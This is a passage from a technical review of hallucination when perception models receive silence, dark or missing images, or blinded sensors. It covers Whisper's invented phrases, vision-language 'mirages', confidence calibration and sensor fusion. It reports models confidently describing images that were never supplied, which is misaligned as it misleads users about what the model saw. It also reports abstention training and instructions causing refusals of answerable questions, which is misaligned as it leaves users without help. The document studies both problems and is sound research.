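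The phrase list works because Whisper often invents the same phrases. "Thank you" and "thanks for watching" accounted for about 35 per cent of the inventions that Barański and colleagues collected. "Thank you" was the most common, but the researchers left it off the list because people also say it in real speech. They kept only phrases that occurred more than four times in their tests and that a separate language model rated as unusual in English. A list also misses invented phrases that aren't on it. When Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala built one from a small set of sounds, it lowered the error rate on UrbanSound8K only from 76.08 to 75.41 per cent.

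Zolkepli collected a much longer list of 40,891 phrases in 100 languages. On real recordings without speech, 53.6 per cent of large-v3's outputs exactly matched a phrase on the list. On clips with speech, roughly 18 to 22 per cent of outputs from the models tested also matched, and deleting those could remove real words. The list is therefore much safer to use after a separate check has found no speech.

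Another option is to lower the 0.6 threshold for discarding a transcript. With the medium-sized Whisper model, a threshold of 0.4 reduced the share of non-speech clips with invented text from 29.49 to 13.08 per cent, while the share of real speech discarded rose from 0.14 to 0.80 per cent. This seems a worthwhile trade-off for many uses. But with large-v3, lowering the threshold to 0.5 reduced the invention rate only from about 47 to 46 per cent. Zolkepli adds that vLLM, a program that companies use to run models, has no setting for this threshold. A voice activity detector avoids that problem because it runs before the recogniser.

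### Changes inside the model

To find which parts of the decoder were responsible for invented text, Wang and colleagues concentrated on its attention heads, which combine information from different positions in the text. Each layer of large-v3's decoder has 20 heads. Switching off three heads cut the error rate on UrbanSound8K from 99.97 to 24.10 per cent, but raised the word error rate on audiobook recordings from 2.12 to 3.57 per cent.

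They then switched the heads back on and retrained only those three, using 105 hours of noise and music with blank transcripts. Inventions fell to 15.51 per cent of clips, and the word error rate was 2.19 per cent, almost the same as at the start. Retraining the whole decoder on the same data cut inventions to 0.01 per cent but raised the word error rate on speech to 100 per cent, the same as for a recogniser that always returns a blank transcript.

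The three-head result is promising, but Wang and colleagues chose the heads and measured the improvement on the same collection of sounds. The only speech they tested came from audiobooks, whose readers speak clearly and continuously, so the test provides little evidence about short phrases between long pauses.

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala leave the model's weights unchanged and edit the numbers that pass through the decoder as it runs. Their method has four steps:

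1. Run Whisper on sounds without speech, and record the decoder's internal state when it invents text and when it correctly returns nothing.
2. Subtract the second kind of state from the first.
3. Find the few directions that account for most of the difference.
4. During transcription, remove the part of each state that lies along those directions.

If h is now the decoder's internal state and the rows of B are the directions, the new state is

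h′ = h − α(hBᵀ)B

where α sets the strength of the change. For example, if the state is (3, 4), the only direction is (1, 0) and α is 1, the new state is (0, 4). The edit raises Whisper's estimate that the segment contains no speech, so the usual filter discards more invented transcripts.

Applying the edit to every recording reduced the share of UrbanSound8K noise clips for which large-v3 invented text from 76.08 to 0.87 per cent, but the filter then discarded 10.50 per cent of clear audiobook recordings. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala therefore prefer a version that makes the edit only if Whisper already gives at least a 5 per cent probability of no speech. With this version, large-v3 invented text for 2.74 per cent of the noise clips, and the filter discarded 2.86 per cent of the audiobook recordings.

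In the paper's own comparison, a voice activity detector is still the better choice for most purposes. Averaged over three collections of sounds, invented text remained in 5.24 per cent of clips with the detector and 4.09 per cent with the selective edit. But on clear audiobooks, the detector gave a word error rate of 2.67 per cent and discarded no recordings, while the edit gave 6.17 per cent. The edit is more attractive where running a second model is impractical.

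Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, make a similar edit in the encoder. They first use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the internal state as a list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Changing some of these features reduced the share of non-speech clips for which large-v3 invented text from 86.88 to 27.33 per cent, with a small loss of accuracy on speech. The encoder's state evidently contains information about whether anyone is speaking that the decoder does not use well enough.

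### Training on silence and speech

The obvious remedy is to train on more recordings without speech. Mesolitica, a developer of Malaysian speech models, did this with turbo, a faster version of Whisper. Its model produced words for 16.7 per cent of Zolkepli's silent clips and 9.3 per cent of the clips of other sounds. The original turbo did so for 59.5 and 80.7 per cent.

But Mesolitica's model also stayed silent when people were talking. Zolkepli tested it on clips in which a speaker repeats a word or phrase several times, and it returned nothing for 58.0 per cent of them. In another test, synthetic voices spoke phrases that Whisper often invents, such as "thank you for watching". Mesolitica's model recovered 41.1 per cent of these phrases, while the original Whisper turbo recovered 68.0 per cent. Mesolitica had also specialised its model in Malay, which may account for part of the loss,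 since the test covered 83 languages.

Zolkepli's remedy is to train on both blank recordings and clips in which the same phrases are actually spoken, so that the words alone do not indicate which answer is right. He retrained large-v3 with 33 combinations of settings, each with and without 22,845 clips of synthetic speech. With the added speech, the model invented less text on real recordings without speech in 31 of the 33 pairs and recovered phrases better in 32.

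The model that Zolkepli considers best wrote words on 2.4 per cent of the silent clips, or one in 42, compared with 61.9 per cent for the original large-v3. Its recovery of spoken phrases rose from 69.8 to 82.7 per cent. On 4,421 real recordings without speech, it did less well:

| Model | Words written where nobody speaks | Spoken phrases recovered | Word error rate on audiobooks |
|---|---|---|---|
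| Original large-v3 | 99.9% | 69.8% | 3.5% |
| Mesolitica's turbo | 8.5% | 41.1% | 10.6% |
| Best settings, without spoken phrases | 15.0% | 51.1% | 4.1% |
| Best settings, with spoken phrases | 47.8% | 82.7% | 4.1% |

With these settings, adding the spoken phrases raised the rate of inventions from 15.0 to 47.8 per cent, one of the two exceptions among the 33 pairs. The model is a large improvement on the original in both respects, but it still writes words for nearly half of the real recordings without speech. Its average character error rate across 58 languages also rose from 0.305 to 0.398. Zolkepli considers a word error rate above 4.0 per cent on audiobooks too high for a usable product, and his preferred model narrowly fails to meet that limit.

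The experiment does not establish why the added speech helps. The addition cut the share of training clips with a blank transcript from 77 to 47 per cent. Adding 22,845 clips of ordinary conversation would have had the same effect on that share, and might have worked as well as the specially chosen phrases. The synthetic voices in the recovery test also came from the same collection as those in training, so some of the improvement may be due to familiarity with the voices.

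### Other recognisers and audio-language models

CTC recognisers have no decoder like Whisper's. They turn each short slice of sound into a character or a blank, so an empty transcript is a normal output. Wang and colleagues found that one such system produced text for 13.52 per cent of UrbanSound8K clips, compared with 99.97 per cent for Whisper. Lacking a language prior can reduce accuracy on real speech, though. In Ginjala and colleagues' tests, a CTC system had a word error rate of 32.15 per cent on phone recordings, against 7.79 per cent for large-v3. Part of that gap comes from the CTC system's training on only 960 hours of audiobooks.

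Newer recognisers use a large language model, trained mainly on text, as the decoder. When Ginjala and colleagues damaged recordings, these recognisers invented less than Whisper did. Inserting silence into the speech hardly affected two families of them, Qwen3-ASR and Canary-Qwen, while Whisper's word error rate rose almost in proportion to the length of the silence. This may be surprising, because *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) cites earlier work on text and images which found that large language models can rely too much on language patterns and too little on the input.

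The researchers also replaced 10 to 30 per cent of the audio with silence in scattered chunks. Whisper added many extra words, 86 per cent of them in repetition loops, while the recognisers with large language models added 38 times fewer extra words. Granite, a recogniser that compresses the audio heavily before passing it to the language model, also produced loops. A strong language prior therefore need not make a recogniser invent words if enough detail from the recording reaches the decoder. However, the comparison may understate guessing because it counts only extra words and leaves out substitutions, such as when a recogniser replaces a missing word with a plausible wrong one.

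Silence can also increase errors much more for some speakers than for others. Inserting silence equal to 25 per cent of a recording's length raised the small Whisper model's word error rate to 4.2 times its former level for African-accented speech, but barely changed it for Canadian speech.

Overall word error rates can hide such problems. *Benchmarking speech-to-text robustness in noisy emergency medical dialogues* (Moser, Stanic and Sariyar, 2025) tested six recognisers on 1,980 noisy recordings of simulated German emergency calls. Accuracy fell most at −2 dB, where the noise is stronger than the speech. The measures included errors in medical terms, but none distinguished misheard words from invented ones, and the test had no recordings without speech.

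A user's question can also mislead general-purpose models that accept audio by implying that someone is speaking. In *HalluAudio*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) played noise to such models and asked what the speaker said. GPT-4o-Audio answered correctly 6.04 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.14 per cent. Neither model is current, so these figures may not apply to their successors. LLaMA-Omni2 scored 99.93 per cent, but it scored 50.38 per cent, about chance, when asked whether two voices overlapped. It may have declined the question about the speaker without detecting that the recording was noise. Asking it the same question about clear speech would show whether it can distinguish speech from noise.

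## Vision-language models given dark, blurred or absent images

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures in ordinary text. The question acts as a prior: "What colour is the plane?" suggests that there is a plane and that it is probably white. If the photograph is too dark to use, or never reaches the model, the model may still produce a fluent answer from the question alone. In *Know What You do Not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4V what was on a sheep in a photograph. It answered with 95 per cent confidence that there was a tag on the ear. After they added noise to the photograph, it answered that there was nothing unusual, again with 95 per cent confidence.

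### From image to answer

Most vision-language models attach an image network to a language model. As Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues explain in *Mirage Probes* (2026), the usual design works in four steps:

1. An image encoder turns each small patch of the picture into a list of numbers.
2. A projection layer converts each list into the form in which the language model represents words.
3. The language model processes the converted patches, followed by the question.
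4. It writes the answer one token at a time, as Whisper's decoder does.

A completely black photograph goes through the same steps as a clear one, so the language model receives the same number of patches, and only their content indicates that there is nothing to see.

With a clear photograph, the model should approximate P(answer | image, question). As the photograph loses information, this approaches P(answer | question), the answer that the wording alone suggests. Ben-Levi and colleagues measure the strength of that suggestion with an index:

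PHI = log P(correct answer | question) − log P(correct answer | neutral prompt)

The neutral prompt is "What is the answer?". For Ovis2.5-2B, a small open model, the index averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions about images, and −0.41 on VQA-RAD, a set of questions about medical scans. If the logarithms are natural, the wording typically made the right answer about 3.3 times as likely on MMMU-Pro and a third less likely on VQA-RAD. Some of this difference may arise because MMMU-Pro questions list the possible answers and the neutral prompt does not.

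### Stated and internal confidence

A user can ask the model to add a number from 0 to 100 to its answer. This stated confidence is text like any other, so it may simply repeat figures that are common in the training data or the prompt. Internal confidence comes from the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens it wrote. A simple version averages them:

c = (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_T) / T

where T is the number of tokens in the answer and p_t is the probability of token t, given the image, the question and the tokens before it.

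Suppose a model names a dish "pad thai", giving "pad" a probability of 0.40 and then "thai" 0.99. The mean of the two is about 0.70 and the geometric mean, also commonly used, is about 0.63, but the probability of the whole answer is 0.40 × 0.99, or about 0.40. Once the model has written "pad", "thai" is almost certain to follow whatever the photograph shows, so including it in the average inflates the model's apparent confidence in the dish.

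Calculating a model's internal confidence requires its token probabilities. Borszukovszki and colleagues did not have these for the commercial models they tested, so they relied on stated confidence.

### Two small models and 100 photographs of food

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, a July 2026 paper by the independent researcher M M Asif Ferdous, compares the two kinds of confidence on the same answers. Ferdous tested Qwen2-VL and SmolVLM, which each have about 2 billion parameters (adjustable values) and can run on cheap hardware. Each model chose the name of the dish in each of 100 photographs from four options. Ferdous then repeated the test on versions of the photographs altered by compression, motion blur, darkness, glare, tilt or reduced resolution, each at three severities. Including the clean photographs, this made 19 conditions and 3,800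 answers across both models.

Qwen2-VL's accuracy was at least 0.87 for every kind of degradation except darkness, and halving the brightness did not reduce its accuracy. But when Ferdous cut brightness to 15 per cent and added noise, accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.22, about the same as guessing among four options. The model's average stated confidence was still 0.87, and it ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90 across all the conditions.

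| Qwen2-VL | Accuracy | Errors (about 100 answers) | AUROC, stated | AUROC, internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.99 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Strong glare | 0.87 | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Strong motion blur | 0.93 | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Much lower resolution | 0.92 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Medium darkness | 0.92 | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Severe darkness | 0.22 | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Up to medium darkness, internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than stated confidence did. The first row is weak evidence for this because, with a single error, the AUROC is just the share of right answers that had higher confidence than that mistake. Ferdous calls the gap statistically robust in four conditions, but Qwen2-VL made only one error in each. The rows for motion blur, lower resolution and medium darkness are more persuasive because the confidence intervals for the two kinds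 of confidence don't overlap there either, and each row includes seven or eight errors, though that is still few.

In severe darkness, internal confidence lost its advantage. Its interval ran from 0.48 to 0.75, so it may have been no better than chance, and stated confidence did at least as well. Average internal confidence was only 0.057 lower than on clean photographs, while accuracy was 0.77 lower. Averaging over tokens may partly explain this, since the later tokens of a dish's name are easy to predict even when the dish is a guess, but the experiment didn't test this explanation.

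Ferdous also tried temperature scaling on the stated confidence. On clean photographs, Qwen2-VL's stated confidence was about 0.90 and its accuracy was 99 per cent, so the best temperature was 0.50, which raises confidence. This cut ECE on clean photographs from 0.090 to 0.002. In severe darkness, the same temperature raised a stated confidence of 0.87 to roughly 0.98, and ECE rose from 0.650 to 0.756. Temperature scaling also raised ECE on badly damaged images for the EVA classifier.

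In a pilot with three prompts and five photographs, SmolVLM stated a usable confidence number in only one of 15 attempts. Its internal confidence was less informative than Qwen2-VL's, with an AUROC of 0.77 on clean photographs and 0.54 in severe darkness. It still named 42 per cent of the dishes correctly in severe darkness, well above chance. This suggests that some of the darkened photographs still contained usable evidence, and that part of Qwen2-VL's failure came from the model rather than the missing light.

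The study is small, with one author, one collection of photographs and two models of similar size. Ferdous darkened the images with software instead of taking them in the dark, and the answer format didn't allow "I can't tell". The prompt for Qwen2-VL also included a sample reply with a confidence of 85, close to the numbers the model gave. Ferdous acknowledges that the prompt may have caused some of the uniformity in those numbers. Repeating the test with different sample numbers would show how much the prompt contributed.

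### When internal confidence is constant too

Ferdous recommends using internal confidence to decide when to pass a case to a person, with a separate check for dark images. This would not have worked for one of the models in Erol (2026), *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*. Erol tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a larger relative of Qwen2-VL, compressed to four bits per parameter. The compressed model answered 55.6 per cent of 2,000 questions about everyday photographs correctly, but its internal confidence, calculated with the geometric mean, averaged 0.999 and was at least 0.9 for every answer.

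Erol concludes that the confidence score is useless for filtering answers. That is probably right in practice, although AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so tiny differences near 0.999 might still rank some right answers above wrong ones. Erol also suggests that short answers may be partly responsible for the high scores, because a model trained to follow instructions can put almost all its probability on one word. On the same questions, the much smaller SmolVLM2-500M was 47.8 per cent accurate but spread its confidence more widely, which gave it an ECE of 0.228, against 0.443 for the larger model.

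The larger model may also have relied more on assumptions about what such scenes usually contain. Erol had GPT-4o sort 100 errors from each model by type, and it attributed 11 of the larger model's errors and three of the smaller model's to such assumptions. GPT-4o was given only the text, so it could not check whether the photographs supported the answers. The two models also differ in size, design and numerical precision, any of which could explain the differences in their results.

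Mild blur reduced accuracy only slightly in this study. Each model lost three points on 100 images that both had answered correctly. The uncompressed version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost none, but a difference of three images is too small to show that compression makes a model more sensitive to blur.

### Refusals in larger models

Borszukovszki and colleagues tested GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, all of which have since been replaced. They asked 36 easy questions, 29 hard ones and 13 that required counting, and damaged the images with noise, defocus or JPEG compression at five severities. They checked more than 3,700 answers by hand because the models phrased correct answers in many ways.

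Stated confidence mostly stayed between 80 and 100 per cent, and expected calibration error (ECE) rose as the images became more degraded, especially on the hard questions. In one series, the researchers gradually blurred a photograph of a bridge in Kyoto. Claude went from naming the bridge to placing the scene at Lake Como in Italy, but its stated confidence never fell below 60 per cent.

For the counting questions, the model had to give a range that would contain the true number 95 per cent of the time. The ranges usually contained it less than 25 per cent of the time, even on undamaged images. The model's best guess was often fairly close, but the range around it was far too narrow.

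Unlike Ferdous's models, these could decline to answer. GPT-4V refused most often on blurred images and had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE). The researchers left refusals out of the scoring, so a model can improve its ECE by refusing, without changing the confidence of the answers it gives. Suppose a model always states a confidence of 0.9 and gets 45 of 50 readable images right, but only 10 of 50 unreadable ones. Its ECE is 0.35. If it declines 40 of the unreadable images and gets two of the remaining ten right, its ECE falls to about 0.12. The refusals help the user by identifying many of the unreadable images, but a stated confidence of 0.9 is no more informative than before.

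Refusing also depends on recognising the damage. The models were more likely to refuse a heavily blurred image than a noisy one, and sometimes they mistook noise for a pointillist painting, which is made of small coloured dots. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which models rarely identified artificially degraded medical images as poor, even when asked to check for poor quality, and another study in which models gave overconfident wrong answers about degraded charts.

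A wrong answer to a blurred image doesn't prove that blur caused it. The model may fail to recognise a rare moth in any photograph, or recognise it and not know where it lives. Vo and colleagues separate these cases with a series of tests:

1. Ask whether the image shows the correct moth, then ask the same about three wrong ones.
2. If the model answers all four correctly, add blur, noise, compression and lower resolution step by step until it no longer does.
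3. For a moth that the model recognises, ask the factual question.
4. If the answer is wrong, name the moth in the question and ask again.

If the model first fails in step 2, the damage caused the failure, because the same model recognised the same moth in the clear image. If naming the moth in step 4 produces the right answer, the model had the fact but failed to retrieve it from the picture. Vo and colleagues also replaced each image with a white canvas and discarded any question that at least one of their four models still answered correctly, because those answers could have come from the wording alone.

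### Images that were never supplied

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, took the empty-input control further and sent no image. Their 200 questions, in 20 categories, each assumed that a picture was attached, such as a request to identify the bird in a photograph. They tested leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. In more than 60 per cent of cases on average, the models answered without mentioning the missing image or expressing doubt. When also instructed to base their statements on the visual evidence, most models answered this way 90 to 100 per cent of the time.

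Some of the answers were very specific. Gemini-3-Pro gave a Texas licence plate as BYR 3342 and counted 98 people in a crowd. GPT-5 identified kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified heart muscle, although neither was shown a tissue slide.

Asadi and colleagues use the term "mirage" for an answer given as if a missing input were present. A hallucination, in their terms, adds false details to a real input, such as an extra object in a photograph the user supplied. A mirage may be correct, because the question can reveal the answer. Ordinary software can help prevent mirages by checking whether a file arrived, but that check won't catch a black image.

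The measurement is somewhat broader than the definition, because the judge, GPT-5, checked only whether a response mentioned the missing image or showed uncertainty. A general answer that described no picture would also count as a mirage. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) applies a similar judge to answers about blank, noisy and unrelated images. One of the paper's prompts asks models for a direct answer without explanation, and for only the option letter when there are options. A model that follows those instructions cannot express doubt, so some of the measured failures may result from the prompt.

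Asadi and colleagues also noticed that the companies' chat applications acknowledged missing images more often than the same models did through developers' programming interfaces. The advantage disappeared when the researchers added a line saying there was one attachment. A business system that inserts such a line automatically could trigger the problem whenever an upload fails.

### Invented text and invented disease

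Text in a picture is particularly risky because a language model has a strong prior for what people write. When Asadi and colleagues asked for the text of a handwritten note without supplying the image, Gemini-3-Pro returned a reminder to check the expiry date of the milk, and Gemini-2.5-Pro returned an apology from someone who was "just not strong enough". Gemini-3-Pro identified the same absent newspaper as Spanish in one setting and Chinese in another, and cited words from it both times.

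In a damaged document, the same prior can help with ordinary words. If a stain covers the middle of "Yours sinc…ly", the phrase is almost certainly "Yours sincerely". An invoice number has no such redundancy. If a stain hides one digit completely and all ten are equally likely, even the best guess will be wrong nine times in ten. Someone checking the transcript without the original can't tell which digit the model guessed.

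The researchers asked Gemini-3-Pro 200 times to describe and diagnose each of five kinds of medical image, without supplying any images. "Normal" and no diagnosis at all were among its most frequent answers, but diseases together were much more common, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. Any diagnosis it gave was definite, much as each sample from a diffusion model shows one definite scene. A user who saw only that answer could not tell that other runs had given different ones. The researchers also told the model that an image was attached, which is more misleading than asking a plain question with the picture missing.

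### Benchmark scores without the pictures

Asadi and colleagues then ran four models on six standard tests of visual understanding, with and without the images. They report that the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy on average when the images were missing. Chance explains part of this, since a model that scores 75 per cent on yes-or-no questions with images would still score about 50 per cent, or two-thirds as much, by guessing at random.

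For three of the tests, the number of correct answers without images allows a direct comparison:

| Accuracy without / with images | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 44% / 62% | 45% / 64% | 32% / 69% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 44% / 66% | 49% / 66% | 38% / 78% |
| MMMU-Pro (college subjects) | 48% / 76% | 50% / 68% | 45% / 81% |

The first two tests offer five options, so guessing would score 20 per cent. All three models did better than that without images, but Gemini-3-Pro kept only about half of its accuracy. On MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM it scored less than half as much without images as with them, which contradicts the paper's claim that every model kept more than half of its accuracy on every test. Gemini-3-Pro seems to have relied on the images considerably more than the overall average suggests.

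Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions from a chest X-ray test, with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same test, it outscored the leading vision-language models and beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. The radiologists had no such training on the test's questions, so the result is better evidence of patterns in the questions than of medical skill in the model.

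GPT-5.1 did worse on all three tests in the table when the prompt stated that the image had been removed and asked for a best guess. Asadi and colleagues infer that when the model answers as if an image were present, it uses cues that it does not use when asked to guess. The evidence comes from only one model, and the prompt that mentioned the missing image also asked for reasons, which alone could have affected the answers.

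The researchers propose cleaning a test by removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without its image. This left about a quarter of the questions in each of the three tests. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA with images fell from 61.5 to 15.4 per cent, which is below chance. A model that only failed to use the images would be expected to score about 20 per cent. The procedure keeps questions whose wording leads models to a wrong option, so the cleaned score underestimates how well a model uses images. Asadi and colleagues recommend the procedure only for comparing the models used in the cleaning, and they do not claim that models never use images.

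### Why training allows it

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the way developers train these models. Training rewards a model for giving the recorded answer a high probability. Let A be the answer, V the image and Q the question. The best model that uses the image then beats the best model that ignores it by

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

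where H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the answer remains. Suppose the answer to "Is the oven on?" is "no" for 90 per cent of the training photographs, and the photograph always settles the matter. The image is then worth 0.47 bits per question, compared with 1 bit if the answers were evenly split. If 99 per cent of the answers were "no", it would be worth only 0.08 bits, and training would give the model little reason to look.

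Standard training data also contain no questions with missing or mismatched images, so nothing in training determines how the model should respond to such questions. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model averages over the images that the question makes likely, and they treat this average as roughly equal to the answer for the single most likely image. This approximation works only if most of the likely images would give the same answer. Likely images of a licence plate would show different numbers, so a true average would spread its probability over thousands of plates. A model that samples one of them still produces a definite number, so a reader could not detect the spread from the text alone.

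Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that mirages come from two different processes. In one, the model answers directly from the question's wording. In the other, it forms an internal representation of an image that isn't there and answers from that. To look for traces of this when an image is present, they compared each model's responses with and without the image, and labelled a response mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words both times. They trained simple classifiers to predict this label from the model's internal activity.

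On VQA-RAD, the classifiers that used the main stream of activity between the models' layers were right 75 per cent of the time for Ovis2.5-2B and 72 per cent for a larger Qwen model. A classifier that used only the words of the response reached 62 and 59 per cent. Accuracy rose above 95 per cent when the classifiers used the change in activity caused by adding the image. That high figure is not very surprising, because the label itself depends on how little the image changes the response.

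Two matching responses also don't prove that the model ignored the image, because the image may have confirmed what the question suggested. Ben-Levi and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and the two processes as a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, removing predictable questions from the training data would reduce the first kind of mirage but not the second.

### Training a model to decline

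Ahmed and colleagues added the missing cases to the training. They paired each question with four images: the correct one, a black one, a wrong one of the same kind (such as another patient's X-ray), and an unrelated one. For the last three, the correct response was to decline to answer. Before this, they trained the projection layer to match questions with the right images.

The method was applied to ten open models, some of them several times with different random starting points. The models gave unsupported answers to between 45.0 and 88.2 per cent of questions with a black or wrong image before training, and to between 2.9 and 18.1 per cent afterwards. The judge model had a written description of the image each model had received, so it did not penalise a model for correctly describing a wrong image. The errors on black images disappeared, and most remaining errors involved wrong images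 of the same kind as the right one. These cases are also hard for people, since two human annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 of them.

The examples of declining to answer seem to matter more than the theory behind the first stage. Ahmed and colleagues prove that a certain training objective rules out models that ignore the image, but training a model with exactly that objective hardly changed the rate of unsupported answers. General refusal training did not produce the improvement either.

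The trained models sometimes decline to answer even when the image is fine. For one model trained from four random starting points, the share of valid questions it declined ranged from 3.5 to 25 per cent, so a developer can't predict the rate from a single run. Simply telling a model to abstain when unsure can be worse. In Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), *When Safety Overrides Vision*, this instruction raised the share of questions that Qwen3-VL-8B declined from zero to between 28 and 56 per cent, depending on the test. The model could have answered many of these questions correctly.

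These results come from open models, and newer versions have replaced the commercial ones that Asadi and colleagues tested, so neither study shows how often the latest commercial models describe absent images. Success on black images is also limited evidence, because the training included black images. Hein and colleagues similarly trained a classifier to be less confident on noise, but it did not become less confident about unfamiliar photographs. Ahmed and colleagues did not include dim photographs, where the right response is less obvious. SmolVLM identified 42 per cent of the dishes at 15 per cent brightness, so a model that declined every photograph that dark would also lose some correct answers.

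## Vehicles with blinded or missing sensors

A car has to keep steering while its software checks whether the cameras still show the road, and at motorway speed it travels about 30 metres every second. It can't safely withhold a response, as a program that answers questions about photographs can when an image is too dark. Many designers therefore fit several kinds of sensor that fail in different conditions and combine their readings. This helps only if the software can estimate how reliable each sensor is at that moment.

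### What weather does to each sensor

A camera collects the light that reaches it from the scene. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes to measure the distance to whatever reflected them. Radar does much the same with radio waves.

Fog weakens light exponentially with distance. In a camera image, the contrast of an object at distance d falls to exp(−βd) of its clear-air value, where β measures the density of the fog. A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so its echo falls to exp(−2βd). When people can see about 100 metres, β is roughly 0.03 per metre. At 50 metres, the camera then receives 22 per cent of an object's clear-air contrast, but the lidar receives only 5 per cent of its clear-air echo. Droplets near the car also reflect some of the pulse, so the lidar may record points in empty air.

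Car radar uses waves about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the size of a fog droplet, so fog hardly affects them. But radar produces a much coarser picture, in which a stopped car can be hard to tell from a road sign or a bridge.

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | Parts of the image turn plain white | Some extra noise | Almost no effect |
| Fog or dust | Distant objects fade | Weaker echoes, false points | Little effect |
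| Heavy rain | Drops on the lens blur the image | Weaker echoes, and a wet road reflects pulses away | Some loss of range |
| Snow | Flakes and white ground hide objects and markings | False points from flakes | Wet snow on the cover can block it |
| Dirt | Hides part of the view | Hides part of the view | Thick mud can block it |
| Dropout | Missing or repeated images | Missing sweeps | Missing scans |

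Dropout is easy to notice when the data stop. A camera that keeps sending its last good image is more dangerous, because the image looks clear but, like the stuck thermometer's reading, no longer reflects current conditions.

### Combining the readings

Engineers call the combination of several sensors' readings sensor fusion. When each sensor has its own detection software, it usually takes five steps:

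1. Align the readings in time. At 30 metres per second, a delay of a tenth of a second shifts the car by 3 metres.
2. Convert them to the same coordinates. An error of one degree in a camera's mounting angle moves an object 50 metres away by almost 0.9 metres.
3. Match the readings that belong to the same object.
4. Give each reading a weight according to its expected error.
5. Combine the readings with each other and with a prediction from the previous moment, which acts as a prior.

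For the fourth step, the standard choice is to weight each reading by the inverse of its variance, the average squared error that the software expects from it. With readings x₁ and x₂ and variances v₁ and v₂, the combined estimate and its variance are

x̂ = (x₁/v₁ + x₂/v₂) / (1/v₁ + 1/v₂)

v = 1 / (1/v₁ + 1/v₂)

If the errors are independent and average zero, no other weights give a smaller expected squared error.

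Suppose the car ahead is 40 metres away. In clear weather the camera gives 41 metres with a variance of 4, and the radar gives 40 metres with a variance of 1. Weighting each reading by the inverse of its variance gives the camera a fifth of the estimate and the radar four-fifths. The result is 40.2 metres with a variance of 0.8, which is lower than either sensor's own.

Then low sun blinds the camera. Its network can't make out the car, so it outputs an estimate of 80 metres, a typical distance on that kind of road. What happens next depends on the variance it gives with that estimate.

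| Camera | Camera reading | Camera variance | Combined distance | Reported standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 41 m | 4 | 40.2 m | 0.9 m |
| Blinded, large variance | 80 m | 400 | 40.1 m | 1.0 m |
| Blinded, same variance as before | 80 m | 4 | 48.0 m | 0.9 m |
| Blinded, very small variance | 80 m | 0.25 | 72.0 m | 0.4 m |

The blinded camera does almost no harm with a variance of 400, but with its old variance of 4 it moves the estimate by 8 metres. The reported uncertainty is still 0.9 metres, as it was in clear weather, because the formula for v contains only the two variances and v stays the same however much the readings disagree.

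A separate check can catch this case by comparing the two readings. If both variances were right, the readings would typically differ by about √(4 + 1), or 2.2 metres, but they differ by 40. The software can therefore detect that something is wrong, though two sensors aren't enough to show which one is wrong. A third sensor could show this, unless fog has degraded two of the three in the same way and they give similar wrong readings.

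Blinded cameras also miss objects altogether, which leaves no reading to compare. Suppose a car and an empty lane start out equally likely, a radar echo makes a car 20 times as likely as an empty lane, and the camera detects nothing. In clear weather the camera misses only 1 per cent of cars and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of empty lanes, so the lack of a detection cuts the odds of a car by a factor of 99, leaving a 17 per cent chance. If the camera is blinded and would detect nothing either way, the lack of a detection is no evidence and the chance is still 95 per cent, but software that keeps using the clear-weather error rates will calculate 17 per cent and drive on.

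So where does the variance come from? Henne, Gansloser and colleagues, in *Machine Learning Methods for Enhanced Reliable Perception of Autonomous Systems*, describe networks that produce one for each input, because a camera's noise isn't constant: a fast-moving camera gives blurrier images than a still one. A common way to train such a network is to minimise

[y − f(x)]² / [2σ²(x)] + ½ log σ²(x)

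where y is now the true distance, f(x) the network's estimate from image x, and σ²(x) its variance. A small variance makes errors expensive, and the logarithm penalises a large one. The best compromise is the average squared error on similar images, so a network that is typically 10 metres out in fog should learn a variance of about 100.

It learns this only if the training images include fog. Henne and colleagues also recommend redundant sensors and a separate detector for unfamiliar input. The detector at least doesn't depend on the network's own confidence.

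Many newer systems skip the explicit variances and feed all the sensors into one network, which learns how much to use each. *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues, 2020) describes such a network, in which each sensor's contribution is scaled using the local entropy of its signal, a measure of how varied the signal is. This suits a fogged camera, since a plain grey image has low entropy. It seems less suited to random noise, which is highly varied but carries no information about the road.

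### When a stream disappears

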